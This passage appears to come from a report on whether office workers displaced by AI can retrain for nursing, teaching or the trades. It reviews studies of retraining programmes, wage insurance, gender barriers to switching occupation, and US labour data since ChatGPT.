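Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers displaced by foreign competition, was more generous. It paid for training and extended unemployment benefits to support people while they studied. The economist Benjamin Hyman evaluated it in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Federal investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some investigators were much stricter than others. Whether a group got a lenient investigator was largely luck, so Hyman could estimate the programme's effect almost as if the government had chosen the groups by lottery.

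Using records on about 300,000 workers, he found that approval raised their total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000, both because more of them were working and because those with jobs earned more. By the tenth year, the annual gain had disappeared. This is encouraging for a 55-year-old, who needs the gain to last only until retirement, but a 40-year-old can't assume that a raise will last for 25 years. Most of these workers did not train for licensed professions such as nursing, so the findings may not apply to people who do.

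The same programme offered some older workers wage insurance. A worker aged 50 or over who found a job paying less than $50,000 could receive half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Suppose an administrative assistant earning the median $48,310 became a home health aide at $35,800. Half of the $12,510 difference is $6,255 a year, so she would reach the $10,000 limit before the end of the second year. A software developer who took a help desk job at $61,900 would get nothing, because the new job pays more than $50,000.

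Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers conclude that the insurance paid for itself through extra taxes and lower benefit payments. Wage insurance may be more useful than retraining for someone too old to recover the cost of a nursing degree. It could also bring more people into care work by subsidising the pay cut they would take, though the subsidy lasts only two years.

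The most impressive results for mid-career workers come from Denmark. In *Changing Tracks* (2023), Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato studied people who had been hurt at work and could no longer do physical jobs, some of whom took a bachelor's degree. To isolate the degree's effect, they compared injured workers whose earlier vocational training qualified them for higher education with those whose training did not. The degree moved people from disability benefits into full-time work, where they earned about 25 percent more than before the injury. The researchers estimate that public support for the retraining paid for itself four times over.

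This is good evidence that adults can change careers when the state supports them through a full degree. But the injured Danes left manual jobs for office and professional ones, the opposite of the move the absorption claim requires. They also chose degrees that built on their experience; for example, a builder might learn to plan and manage construction. A displaced accountant who became an electrician could use much less of what she knew. If AI reduces demand for office work, injured builders will also have fewer jobs to retrain for.

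### Retraining workers from AI-exposed jobs

The direct evidence on AI exposure comes from federal job centre records, which cover far more people than any trial, but nobody assigned the training at random. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched 108,215 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who had received only job-search help. Both people in a pair had to come from the same broad type of occupation, have a similar level of AI exposure and leave the programme in the same year. The researchers also matched on age, education, sex and location as closely as they could.

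The table shows how much more the trainees earned than their matches over the three quarters after the programme, in 2010 dollars. The percentages are relative to the trainees' own earnings beforehand.

| Group of trainees | Extra earnings per quarter | Percentage of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Came from a job with high AI exposure | $1,466 | 13% |
| Came from a job with low AI exposure | $1,945 | 20% |
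| Aimed for a job with high AI exposure | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aimed for a job with low AI exposure | $2,272 | 24% |

All four groups did better than their matches, including people from the customer service and clerical jobs that AI threatens. Among trainees from exposed jobs, those who aimed at AI-intensive work gained $1,039, which is 54 percent less than those who aimed at less exposed jobs. Hyman and colleagues report a penalty of 29 percent because they compare the $1,039 with the $1,466 average for all trainees from exposed jobs, which includes people who aimed at AI-intensive work. The 54 percent figure seems more useful for someone choosing a course.

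This gives only limited support to the advice to move into care or the trades, because low-exposure jobs include many kinds of work. Customer service representatives tended to become truck drivers and movers, while nursing assistants often raised their pay by becoming registered nurses. For most of the period, the exposure scores also reflect how easily older software, rather than today's AI, could do a job.

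Hyman and colleagues also estimate that between 25 and 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them can move to better-paid and more AI-intensive work. Paralegals count as a success because many moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk. But AI can do much of a claims clerk's work, so the move may only postpone their next layoff.

The gains came mostly from the latest years, when employers were badly short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that firms were hiring people they would normally have rejected, and that a certificate helped them choose. This may partly explain why the national trial, which took place in a weak economy, found no benefit from training. The job market after mass office layoffs would probably be more like the one during the national trial.

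The other likely explanation is that the trainees were more promising than their matches. Job centre staff decide who may train. Hyman and colleagues think this makes the choice partly random, but staff have good reason to pick people they expect to succeed. Matching can't account for motivation, which nobody recorded. The two groups had similar earnings before the programme, which is reassuring, but a motivated clerk and a discouraged one can earn the same until they both lose their jobs.

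### Why the records look too good

Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million completed periods of participation in the same federal system. Among people with enough data, 27 percent were in the same occupation afterwards and 45 percent were in the same industry. Only about one participant in twenty had any training, so these figures don't show that retraining usually fails to change careers. The rest mostly had help finding a job, and it isn't surprising that many found one like their last.

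Jacobs and Canedy scored each person half on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involved fewer routine tasks, which older automation could do most easily. By this measure, 61 percent of people who trained improved their position, compared with 58 percent of those who did not train. The improvement came mainly from pay, and most people moved to work that was about as routine as before.

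Apprenticeships did well, with 71 percent of apprentices improving. The rate was the same for courses designed for a particular employer and slightly higher, at 73 percent, for basic job-readiness courses. But the apprentices' average gain in pay was no larger than that of people who had no training. Employers had also picked the apprentices, who made up only about 1 percent of trainees. The figures fit the view that training works best when it comes with a job, but they don't prove it.

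Among people who trained, the share working in hospitals, clinics and care homes rose from about 14 percent to 23 percent. Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses each made up about 5 percent of those whose new occupation is known. The most common new job was truck driver, at 16 percent. So publicly funded training moves some people into care, but not on a scale that would absorb many office workers.

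Even these modest results are probably too favourable, as Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge. They could calculate a score only for people who had earnings afterwards. If 100 people enter a programme, 60 find work and 36 of those improve their position, the calculated success rate is 60 percent (36 of the 60), although only 36 percent of those who entered succeeded. Only about 1 percent of the records had the occupations and pay needed for the full score, and the areas that keep good records may also run better programmes. Hyman and colleagues likewise limited their main sample to people with earnings in all six quarters they observed, though their results changed little when they included people without earnings.

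Before-and-after comparisons also overstate the gains from training because people often seek it just after their pay has fallen, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Suppose a clerk who normally earns $11,000 a quarter has her hours cut, earns $7,000, takes a course and then finds a job at $10,000. The comparison would show a 43 percent raise, although she earns less than she did before her hours were cut. Hyman and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing trainees with matched job seekers who had a similar dip, but it remains in Jacobs and Canedy's scores.

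However, both studies stop within a year of the programme ending. Someone who has just qualified as a nurse or is starting an apprenticeship may still be near the bottom of the pay scale, so the records could miss some of the benefit of the longest courses.

### How few were well-paid professionals

Hardly anyone in these studies resembled a displaced lawyer or software developer. The trainees Hyman and colleagues studied had earned about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars, and the most common jobs in the most exposed group were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Jacobs and Canedy's trainees had a median age of 30 and had earned about half as much as the participants who didn't train. Karen Ni, one of the researchers on the Hyman study, warns in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* against concluding that "everyone should go do a job-training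 program".

Low earners have more room to improve. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of people who improved their position fell as education rose. It was also lower in New York and Massachusetts than in Alabama and Mississippi, where a fairly ordinary job is more likely to be a step up. About 65 percent of people in their early twenties improved their position, compared with 47 percent of those aged 60 to 64. A well-paid professional of 55 is therefore likely to do worse than the averages suggest, though she might be better at passing the exams.

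The results are more useful for predicting what would happen to clerical workers than to highly paid workers such as developers. Someone who earned $45,000 in customer service is fairly similar to the people in the federal records. For a developer who earned three times that, the evidence comes mostly from the Danish study and the small schemes for aerospace engineers.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

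A trial can show that training helps the people who get it even if they only take jobs that others would have had. The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), which studied a French programme that helped unemployed young graduates look for work. Displacement here means losing out to another job seeker, rather than losing a job. The researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local areas, from none to all, and then chose the individuals at random.

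After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than people in the same area who were not. Part of the gap arose because those not offered help did worse than similar people in areas with no programme. This effect was strongest where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with one another. The gains also faded, and the programme seems to have created very little extra employment overall.

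This was help with job hunting, which gives people no new skills. Training a nurse for a vacancy that a hospital can't fill should harm other job seekers much less. But if many displaced office workers trained for the same few jobs, some would take jobs that other applicants would have got. A government that judged the policy by the trainees' results would then overestimate how much it had raised employment.

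People can also compete for training places before they are qualified, as in Levy Yeyati's queue for training. In the Californian lottery, each winner took a place that a loser had also wanted. The 44 percent gain is the benefit to one person of being admitted, and more applicants would not produce more nurses unless the number of places also grew.

*Nurses' education, employment, and heterogeneous effects of admission* (Graber and Kirkebøen, 2026) examines the effect of adding nursing school places, using data on 33,441 people who applied to nursing schools in Norway between 1998 and 2010. Norwegian schools admit applicants by a score based mainly on school grades, so people just above and just below the cut-off are very similar. An offer made applicants 19 percentage points more likely to be working as nurses 10 to 20 years later. It made almost no difference to whether they had a job,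 since those who missed out mostly found other work.

The effect is small partly because 42 percent of people who narrowly missed an offer got in later and completed a nursing degree within ten years. Most who got in later took places on courses that were also full, so they probably kept someone else out. Graber and Kirkebøen allow for this and estimate that filling 100 extra places would eventually produce between 29 and 61 working nurses, probably closer to 61. The rest would drop out, choose other work, or have become nurses anyway.

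At 61 nurses per 100 places, a country that wanted 50,000 more nurses would have to fill about 82,000 extra places. The number might be higher or lower for displaced office workers, because half of the Norwegian applicants were 22 or younger and none paid tuition. Older applicants who were not offered a place were less likely to get in later, so an extra place made more difference to them.

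## Surveys and field experiments on willingness to switch

Most of the people in those trials had applied for training, so the results don't show how many others would want it. Gender probably matters a lot too, because switching would often mean joining an occupation dominated by the other sex. Most software developers are men, while most nurses, care assistants and primary school teachers are women. Clerical workers are mostly women, and very few women work in the trades.

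American men have been slow to move into health care. They held 23 percent of health care jobs in 1980 and 22 percent in 2024, according to Martsolf and Case (2026), in *Healthcare is the new working-class jobs engine*. Over roughly that period, health care added about 10 million jobs and manufacturing lost about 6 million. Low pay is part of the reason men's share hasn't grown. Among full-time male workers without a bachelor's degree, median earnings are $49,700 in health care and $53,800 in other fields. But low pay can't explain why only about 13 percent of nursing workers are men, a figure from Yavorsky and Dill (2020), in *Unemployment pushes more men to take on female-dominated jobs*.

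### Recruiting men into social work

The best experiment on attracting men to caring work took place in Britain in 2017, when a national programme was recruiting graduates to train as social workers for two years on about £26,000 a year. The programme took people from any industry, though the average candidate was only 27. The economist Alexia Delfino varied the email that invited 5,417 registered candidates, 1,013 of them men, to apply (*Breaking Gender Barriers*, 2021).

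Some emails had a photograph of a male social worker and others a photograph of a female one. Separately, the emails gave either 66 or 89 percent as the share of an earlier group of recruits who had received top ratings for their work with families. Both figures came from the programme's records. Another group of candidates received an ordinary email with no photograph or figure.

The man's photograph had no detectable effect on men, but the lower success rate raised the share of men who applied from 52 to 59 percent. Delfino estimates that a pay rise of about 11 percent would have had the same effect on a man of average ability.

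Follow-up surveys suggest why worse results would attract more applicants. People who saw the 89 percent figure expected to do about equally well whether or not they thought they had a talent for the job. Those who saw the 66 percent figure expected talent to matter more. The surveys did not support another possible explanation, that men thought the lower figure meant the job was easier to get (Delfino 2024, *Bridging the gender gap*).

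The lower figure also attracted better applicants. The programme offered jobs to 16 percent of the male applicants who had seen it and 10 percent of those who had seen the higher one. Over the next two years, the men hired after seeing the lower figure scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in assessments and were no more likely to quit. But only 43 men in this comparison took jobs, so the results on performance and quitting are uncertain.

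Men who saw the 66 percent figure were only 4.9 points more likely to apply than men who got the ordinary email, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that men respond to what they learn about a caring job, but an employer can't be confident that this message would work better than its usual advertisement. The photograph of a man also reduced women's applications by 7.5 percent. Women outnumbered men four to one among the candidates, so advertising aimed at men could lose an employer more applicants than it gained.

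### Status and "women's work"

A job's reputation as women's work seems to put men off. In experiments for a thesis at Boston University, Suh gave 824 unemployed job seekers a careers questionnaire and then told them, at random, that they suited either a job that people see as very masculine or one that people see as very feminine. Suh told everyone that the job's pay and quality were about average. Men rated their interest at 5.77 out of 7 for the masculine job and 5.34 for the feminine one. Women's ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

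Men also thought the feminine job had lower status and were less comfortable telling family and friends about the result. Both reactions partly explained their lower interest. In a related experiment, a message about the respect nurses receive increased men's interest in nursing more than a 20 percent pay rise did, according to *Masculinity Over Money?*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

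Lund University's *Why do not more men enter pink-collar jobs?* describes a study of people's actual occupations, in which the economist Natalie Irmert compared children of immigrants who grew up in the same European country but whose parents came from different places. Men were less likely to do a job that women dominated in their parents' country of origin, even though the men all faced the same wages and employers. Women seemed much less constrained by such norms.

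These findings are compatible with the photographs failing in Britain. The picture of a man lowered people's guess at the share of applicants who were women only from about 74 to 68 percent, and it hardly changed how desirable men thought the job was for a man. The British candidates had also already registered an interest, so the men most worried about status were probably not among them.

### Waiting for the old job

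The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz uses the term "retrospective wait unemployment" for people who stay out of work while looking for the kind of job they used to have. He was discussing former factory workers who would not consider care work. PHI's *Men Avoid Direct Care Jobs, Compounding Workforce Shortage* (2017) quotes him as saying their problem was "not a skill mismatch, but an identity mismatch".

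People may also wait for financial reasons. Herz (2017), in *Specific Human Capital and Wait Unemployment*, compared Americans displaced between 1983 and 2012 who had found work in their old occupation. In New York, industrial engineers had been out of work about three weeks longer than waiters. In Bakersfield, a much smaller labour market in California, the difference was almost nine weeks. Engineers who change occupation lose the value of years of training, while waiters lose little. Engineers therefore have more reason to wait for a job in their old occupation, and they wait longer where such jobs are rare. Herz calculates that American unemployment would be between 9 and 18 percent lower if people could change occupation without losing the value of their skills.

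Displaced professionals tend to return to their old work. In a 1998 survey, they were the group most likely to be back in the same occupation (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Displaced professional workers most likely to return to same occupation*, 1999). If AI reduced the number of programming jobs everywhere, programmers in New York would have fewer openings nearby, more like those in Bakersfield, and at first people might wait longer before giving up on finding programming work.

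Yavorsky and Dill found that American men who had been unemployed were significantly more likely to enter mostly female occupations than men who changed jobs without a spell of unemployment. This suggests that identity is not the main obstacle. The unemployed men who entered them earned 4 percent more on average than before, while those who took other kinds of job earned the same or less.

However, the study covers only men who moved into a new job, so it leaves out anyone still waiting for one. The 4 percent is also a poor guide to what other men would gain, because some may have accepted such a job only if it was a step up. Most importantly for AI, UNC Charlotte's *Unemployment encourages men to seek traditionally female jobs* quotes Yavorsky as saying that many of the men went from manual work into entry-level white-collar jobs. Those jobs are among the ones AI threatens most, and a displaced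 office worker would be trying to move in the opposite direction.

Nursing is harder to enter at short notice. The economists Abigail Wozniak and Elizabeth Munnich found that a weak job market early in men's careers made them less likely to become nurses, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Access to education, changing gender roles driving more men into nursing*. A man who needs money quickly can start an office job within weeks but can't spend two years on a course.

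### Women entering the trades

More than 90 percent of secretaries and administrative assistants are women, while women hold only about 4 percent of construction trade jobs. In Suh's experiment, calling a job masculine did not reduce women's interest, which suggests that the label is not the main obstacle. But the experiment did not test whether working on a building site with an otherwise male crew would deter them.

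How women are treated once they enter the trades may matter more. In a 2021 survey of about 2,600 tradeswomen by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, 44 percent had left the industry or seriously considered leaving, and about a quarter said they frequently or always faced harassment for being women. The women chose whether to answer, so those with bad experiences may be overrepresented, although the survey probably missed many women who had left. Building sites also tend to open before nurseries do, which is a problem for single mothers however well they are treated at work.

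Only about 10,000 registered construction apprentices were women in 2023. Tripling that number would add about 20,000 places, while customer service alone employs more than 2.5 million Americans. Most displaced clerical women seem more likely to get a raise by moving into nursing or teaching than into construction.

### What people will pay for better conditions

Office workers who move may also lose comfortable working conditions, and economists have estimated how much pay people would give up to keep them. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for American call-centre jobs a choice between positions with different wages and conditions. On average, the applicants would give up 8 percent of their pay to work from home, and 20 percent to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice. Zoë Cullen and colleagues later studied technology workers' choices between real job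 offers and estimated that these workers would accept a 25 percent pay cut for a partly or fully remote job. Nicole Maestas and colleagues asked Americans to choose between hypothetical jobs and found that avoiding heavy physical work was worth roughly 15 percent of pay.

These valuations can be compared with the pay gaps. Suppose a customer service representative earns the median $44,770 working from home. If she values working from home at 8 percent of her pay and avoiding heavy physical work at 15 percent, a job with neither advantage would have to pay about $57,300 to be equally attractive (44,770 / (0.92 × 0.85)). The median electrician earns $63,190, so most of the raise would only make up for the worse conditions. The table applies the same method to other moves.

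| Move | Change in median pay | Change after allowing for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service to home health aide | −20% | −37% |
| Customer service to electrician | +41% | +10% |
| Customer service to registered nurse | +118% | +70% |
| Help desk to registered nurse, home working worth 8% | +58% | +23% |
| Help desk to registered nurse, home working worth 25% | +58% | About zero |

A developer who valued working from home as much as the technology workers did would therefore gain almost nothing by leaving a remote help desk job for nursing, even before paying for the course. This may help explain why so few people take up retraining that looks very profitable. The table understates the gain from switching for anyone who already has to go into an office every day, and for nurses whose work is not especially heavy. It also leaves out working hours. Home care agencies often change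 an aide's schedule at short notice, while teachers know theirs a year ahead and have long holidays.

Average preferences matter less when only a few people switch. Some office workers would enjoy physical work, and others hate working from home. A hospital with 50 vacancies needs to attract only people like them, but to absorb millions of displaced workers, employers would have to attract people who mind physical or on-site work much more.

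### Injury and age

In 2023 American employers recorded about 3.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in health care and social assistance, compared with 2.3 in construction and well under 1 in finance and insurance. Lifting patients is a common cause of back injuries. Construction firms may fail to report many of their less serious injuries, and construction is far deadlier than care work, with around 10 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, nearly three times the average for all jobs.

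People often enter nursing and the trades well after leaving school. American nurses who qualified in the mid-2000s were about 31 on average when they graduated, and apprentices typically start in their late twenties, so a 35-year-old office worker would not be unusually old in either. There is much less evidence on people who start after 50, who were only a small part of the groups studied and may already have bad knees or backs.

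### What people say and what they do

Surveys probably exaggerate how many people would change careers. In Suh's experiment, even men who were told they suited a very feminine job rated their interest in it at 5.34 out of 7 on average, well above the midpoint. If that much interest regularly led to a career change, men would surely hold more than 22 percent of health care jobs.

The British experiment better shows how interest turns into action. Every candidate had filled in a three-to-five-minute form, yet almost half of the men never applied. Of the 807 men who received one of the four experimental emails, 67 got an offer and 43 accepted it. The employer's rejections account for much of the drop, but it had not rejected the men who stopped after the first form.

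Surveys can overstate willingness to switch, because saying yes commits respondents to nothing and the questions rarely mention that retraining may require a year without pay or a chemistry course. Some people may also be expressing worry about their present job more than a wish to do another. Surveys of people in work could instead understate willingness, since someone who would never consider care work today might think again after six months without a salary, though that person would still have to qualify for a place at a nursing school.

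Career changers' accounts are useful mainly for showing why they switched. Heath Morrison, who runs the training company Teachers of Tomorrow, told Yoder that many new participants had feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs and saw teaching as safer. Because those participants had already signed up, their reasons are little guide to the views of office workers who were put off by the salary.

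### Those who move willingly, and whether they stay

Some people do accept lower pay for work they find more meaningful or secure. Keon Davis, the marketing student who became a teacher, promised to teach for two years and is now in his third. He told Yoder that the job depends on building trust with pupils, which he thinks AI can't do. Glenn Fletcher became a nurse after a lumber mill laid him off during the financial crisis. In an interview summarised in KFF Health News' *Evolving Gender Roles, Shrinking Job Opportunities*, he described "a really good feeling" at night from having helped people.

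Evidence from larger samples is more mixed. Delfino reports that 60 to 70 percent of people who finish the British social work programme stay in similar jobs. The sociologist Margarita Torre followed American men's careers from 1979 to 2006. In the World Economic Forum's *Is social pressure making men leave typically ‘female’ jobs?* (2019), she reports that when men who had come to a mostly female occupation from another field changed jobs, only a quarter stayed in mostly female work. Elementary teachers and social workers were among the most likely to leave.

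Torre's figure counts only the newcomers who changed jobs, so it does not mean that three quarters of all newcomers left. But it suggests that many men treat such work as a stopgap, especially in low-status jobs. Hospitals would therefore probably keep a larger share of new male nurses than care agencies would of new male aides. The men in Torre's study had other work to go back to, so a developer who becomes a nurse because AI has taken over programming might stay longer than they did, even if he dislikes nursing.

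## Worker and enrolment data since generative AI arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so American statistics now cover more than three years in which AI could have pushed office workers into other occupations. Employers have hired fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs, but there is little sign that AI has displaced many experienced workers. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in August 2026, or about 7 million people, according to official figures reported by Hunt Scanlon (2026).

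### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Employment at the firms in the study has risen by about 6 percent since November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so these records show no economy-wide displacement.

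Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

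The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Almost the reverse happened at the telephone exchanges, where existing operators suffered and the next generation found other work. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job in customer service may well choose nursing instead, but because she is just starting work, her choice is weak evidence of what a displaced 45-year-old accountant would do.

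Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to the AI, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay in jobs exposed to AI has hardly changed relative to other jobs, though the payroll figures leave out bonuses and company shares.

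### Slower hiring and higher unemployment

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) compared unemployment across occupations using the household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. Unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points between late 2022 and May 2026 in occupations where AI could greatly speed up at least three quarters of the tasks, such as software development, bookkeeping and data entry. It rose by 0.6 points in the next most exposed group, which includes secretaries, accountants and customer service representatives, and by 0.4 points in less exposed occupations.

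The most exposed group makes up only 4 percent of the labour force. The comparison also leaves out many people looking for their first job. When they are included, the increase in the least exposed group grows to 0.9 points, so the difference between the groups may be smaller than it looks.

Unemployment rose mainly because people without work took longer to find it, while layoffs differed little between exposed and other workers. If *s* percent of workers lose their jobs each month and *f* percent of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). Since 2012, exposed workers in industries that use a lot of AI have averaged close to 0.7 for *s* and 23 for *f*, which gives a rate of 3.0 percent. If *f* drops to 18 and *s* stays the same, the rate rises to 3.7 percent.

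Ahn and Carollo put their estimates of the long-run trends in *s* and *f* into this formula to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump. They find that it has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since ChatGPT appeared, or about 340,000 people. A second method, which covers only structural unemployment (the kind caused by a mismatch between job seekers and vacancies), gives a rise of 0.1 to 0.15 points. Both estimates are very uncertain. Even the higher one is small compared with the 4 million people a year who lose their jobs at the peak of Levy Yeyati's slower transition.

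Workers in jobs exposed to AI also became less likely to move to a new employer. But from about 2025, those in the most exposed occupations increasingly reported that their duties had changed within the same job. Employers seem to be rearranging work around AI more than dismissing people. In the first half of 2026, hiring of exposed workers showed some signs of recovery in industries that use a lot of AI.

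### People who did lose their jobs

Every two years the government surveys people who lost jobs because their employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished the position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million such workers from 2023 to 2025, of whom 3.3 million had been in the job for at least three years. The second figure is 746,000 higher than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. But employers were very short of staff for much of that earlier period, so some increase was likely even without AI. Manufacturing accounted for 19 percent of the losses, more than any other industry.

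About two thirds of the long-serving workers had a new job by January 2026, almost the same share as in the survey two years before. The rate was 69 percent for people who had lost sales and office jobs and 65 percent for managers and professionals, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But among people who had gone from one full-time job to another, 49 percent were earning at least as much as in their old job, down from 62 percent in the earlier survey.

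The bureau's summary doesn't report which occupations people moved into, but the survey does collect this information. Huckfeldt used earlier rounds to compare people who changed occupation with those who stayed. Researchers could use the new round to look for accountants who became teachers, but they would not find many, because the household survey covers only about one American household in 2,200. The 3.3 million long-serving workers correspond to about 1,500 respondents.

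### Explanations other than AI

Several things besides AI could have hurt young office workers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared occupations that were alike in some of these respects. The table shows the change in employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth.

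| Occupations made comparable in | Relative change in young workers' employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Opportunities to work from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors, and leaving out technology firms and computing occupations makes little difference. The role of remote work is still in dispute. The economists Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method on the payroll records as closely as they could and still found a link with AI.

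Of the three adjustments, the one for education reduces the gap most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, and there it extends to people aged up to 30, so experience may protect clerks, for example, less than it protects lawyers.

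Something other than AI probably started the decline in exposed occupations. They did unusually well early in the pandemic but began losing ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were roughly back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. If the decline had only reversed the pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but young workers in exposed jobs have since lost about another 17 points relative to others. Over-hiring in the pandemic therefore can't easily explain why the decline went on for so long.

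ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2.2 points in a large national survey, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's payroll records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing about 25 points *faster* in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

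This could mean that some young people who would once have joined a bank have found office work in hospitals, schools and government. Care and teaching would then be absorbing them in a sense, although a hospital billing clerk is as exposed to AI as any other clerk. But the evidence is thin, because a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey seems to account for about half of the 25 points.

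Ahn and Carollo suggest that firms may also be holding back on hiring because they don't know how the economy will develop or what AI will soon be able to do. If so, AI could reduce hiring before it replaces anyone, and hiring could recover once firms know what they need.

AI probably explains part of the fall in entry-level hiring, though nobody has shown how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim AI caused the gap.

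### Checking the claim of a mobility trap

Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, report that people leaving declining, AI-exposed occupations are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. In actual moves, about 136 people entered a declining occupation for every 100 who entered a growing one, not the 520 that this ratio would imply.

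Song and colleagues used a yearly supplement to the household survey, which asks people whether their current job is the same as their main job the previous year. About 24,000 respondents had changed occupation. An occupation counts as declining if it is officially projected to shrink over the next ten years. The table gives the actual shares of movers, calculated from the study's figures.

| Occupation they left | Moved to a declining occupation | Moved to a stable one | Moved to a growing one |
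|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% |

People who left declining occupations moved into other declining ones more often than anyone else did, but they moved into growing ones about as often as people who left stable occupations.

The 5.2 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the size of each occupation. For example, if growing occupations employ 300 people and declining ones employ 100, and 30 movers enter each group, movers are three times as likely to enter a declining occupation, relative to the number of jobs in each group. In the model, people leaving a declining occupation have odds of 2.44 of entering another declining one, and 0.47 of entering a growing one, both compared with entering a stable one. Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives 5.2.

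A note in the study describes these odds as comparisons with workers from stable occupations, but its detailed results show that they are not. The same calculation for people leaving stable occupations gives 1.48 / 0.43, or about 3.4. Workers from declining occupations are therefore only about 1.5 times as inclined as workers from stable ones towards declining rather than growing occupations. The phrase "5.2 times more likely" greatly exaggerates this disadvantage.

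The pay findings also look better than the summary suggests. The "nearly 70 percent" who did not move up went from one declining occupation to another. About 41 percent of everyone leaving a declining occupation entered one with median pay at least 5 percent higher, compared with 34 percent of people leaving stable occupations and 31 percent leaving growing ones. (These estimates are for white workers aged 35 to 56 with only a high school education.) Declining occupations pay less to begin with, which makes moving up easier.

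The study provides little evidence about generative AI because it uses surveys from even-numbered years between 2018 and 2024, and only the last one came after ChatGPT. It also does not separate out care, the trades or teaching. A bookkeeper who becomes a data scientist and one who becomes a nurse both count as moving to a growing occupation. Official projections now show school teaching shrinking slightly, so a clerk who became a teacher could count as remaining in a declining occupation, even if she doubled her pay.

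### Are more people changing occupation?

In *AI and Jobs*, published in August 2025 by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the same household survey to see what workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations were doing a year later. The share who had changed occupation had been flat since mid-2022 and was lower than before the pandemic. The share who had moved to a less exposed occupation was well below its 2018 level. A large movement from office jobs into care or the trades should have raised that second figure.

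They also found that unemployment had risen less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed, by 0.30 percentage points compared with 0.94. This seems to contradict Ahn and Carollo, but the data stop in early 2025, more than a year before Ahn and Carollo's, and the exposed group is a fifth of workers, while Ahn and Carollo's is the most exposed 4 percent. The main results also use a different measure of exposure. When they tried the measure that Ahn and Carollo prefer, unemployment had risen slightly more among exposed workers.

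*AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that 38.5 percent of people who switch jobs now move to a different type of role, up from 35 percent in 2019. This appears to show the opposite trend, but the share can rise without more people changing career, because people have been switching jobs less. For example, if 100 people switched jobs in 2019 and only 90 did so now, about 35 would have changed career in both cases.

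The jobs people move into in the Revelio figures are mostly other office jobs. The fastest-growing is AI project coordinator, and AI engineer is also in the top five. Many of the people moving into these two jobs come from research and data analysis. Data-centre technician, also in the top five, is the closest to a skilled trade, and advertisements for it rose by 28 percent over two years. But Revelio doesn't report how many technicians came from office jobs.

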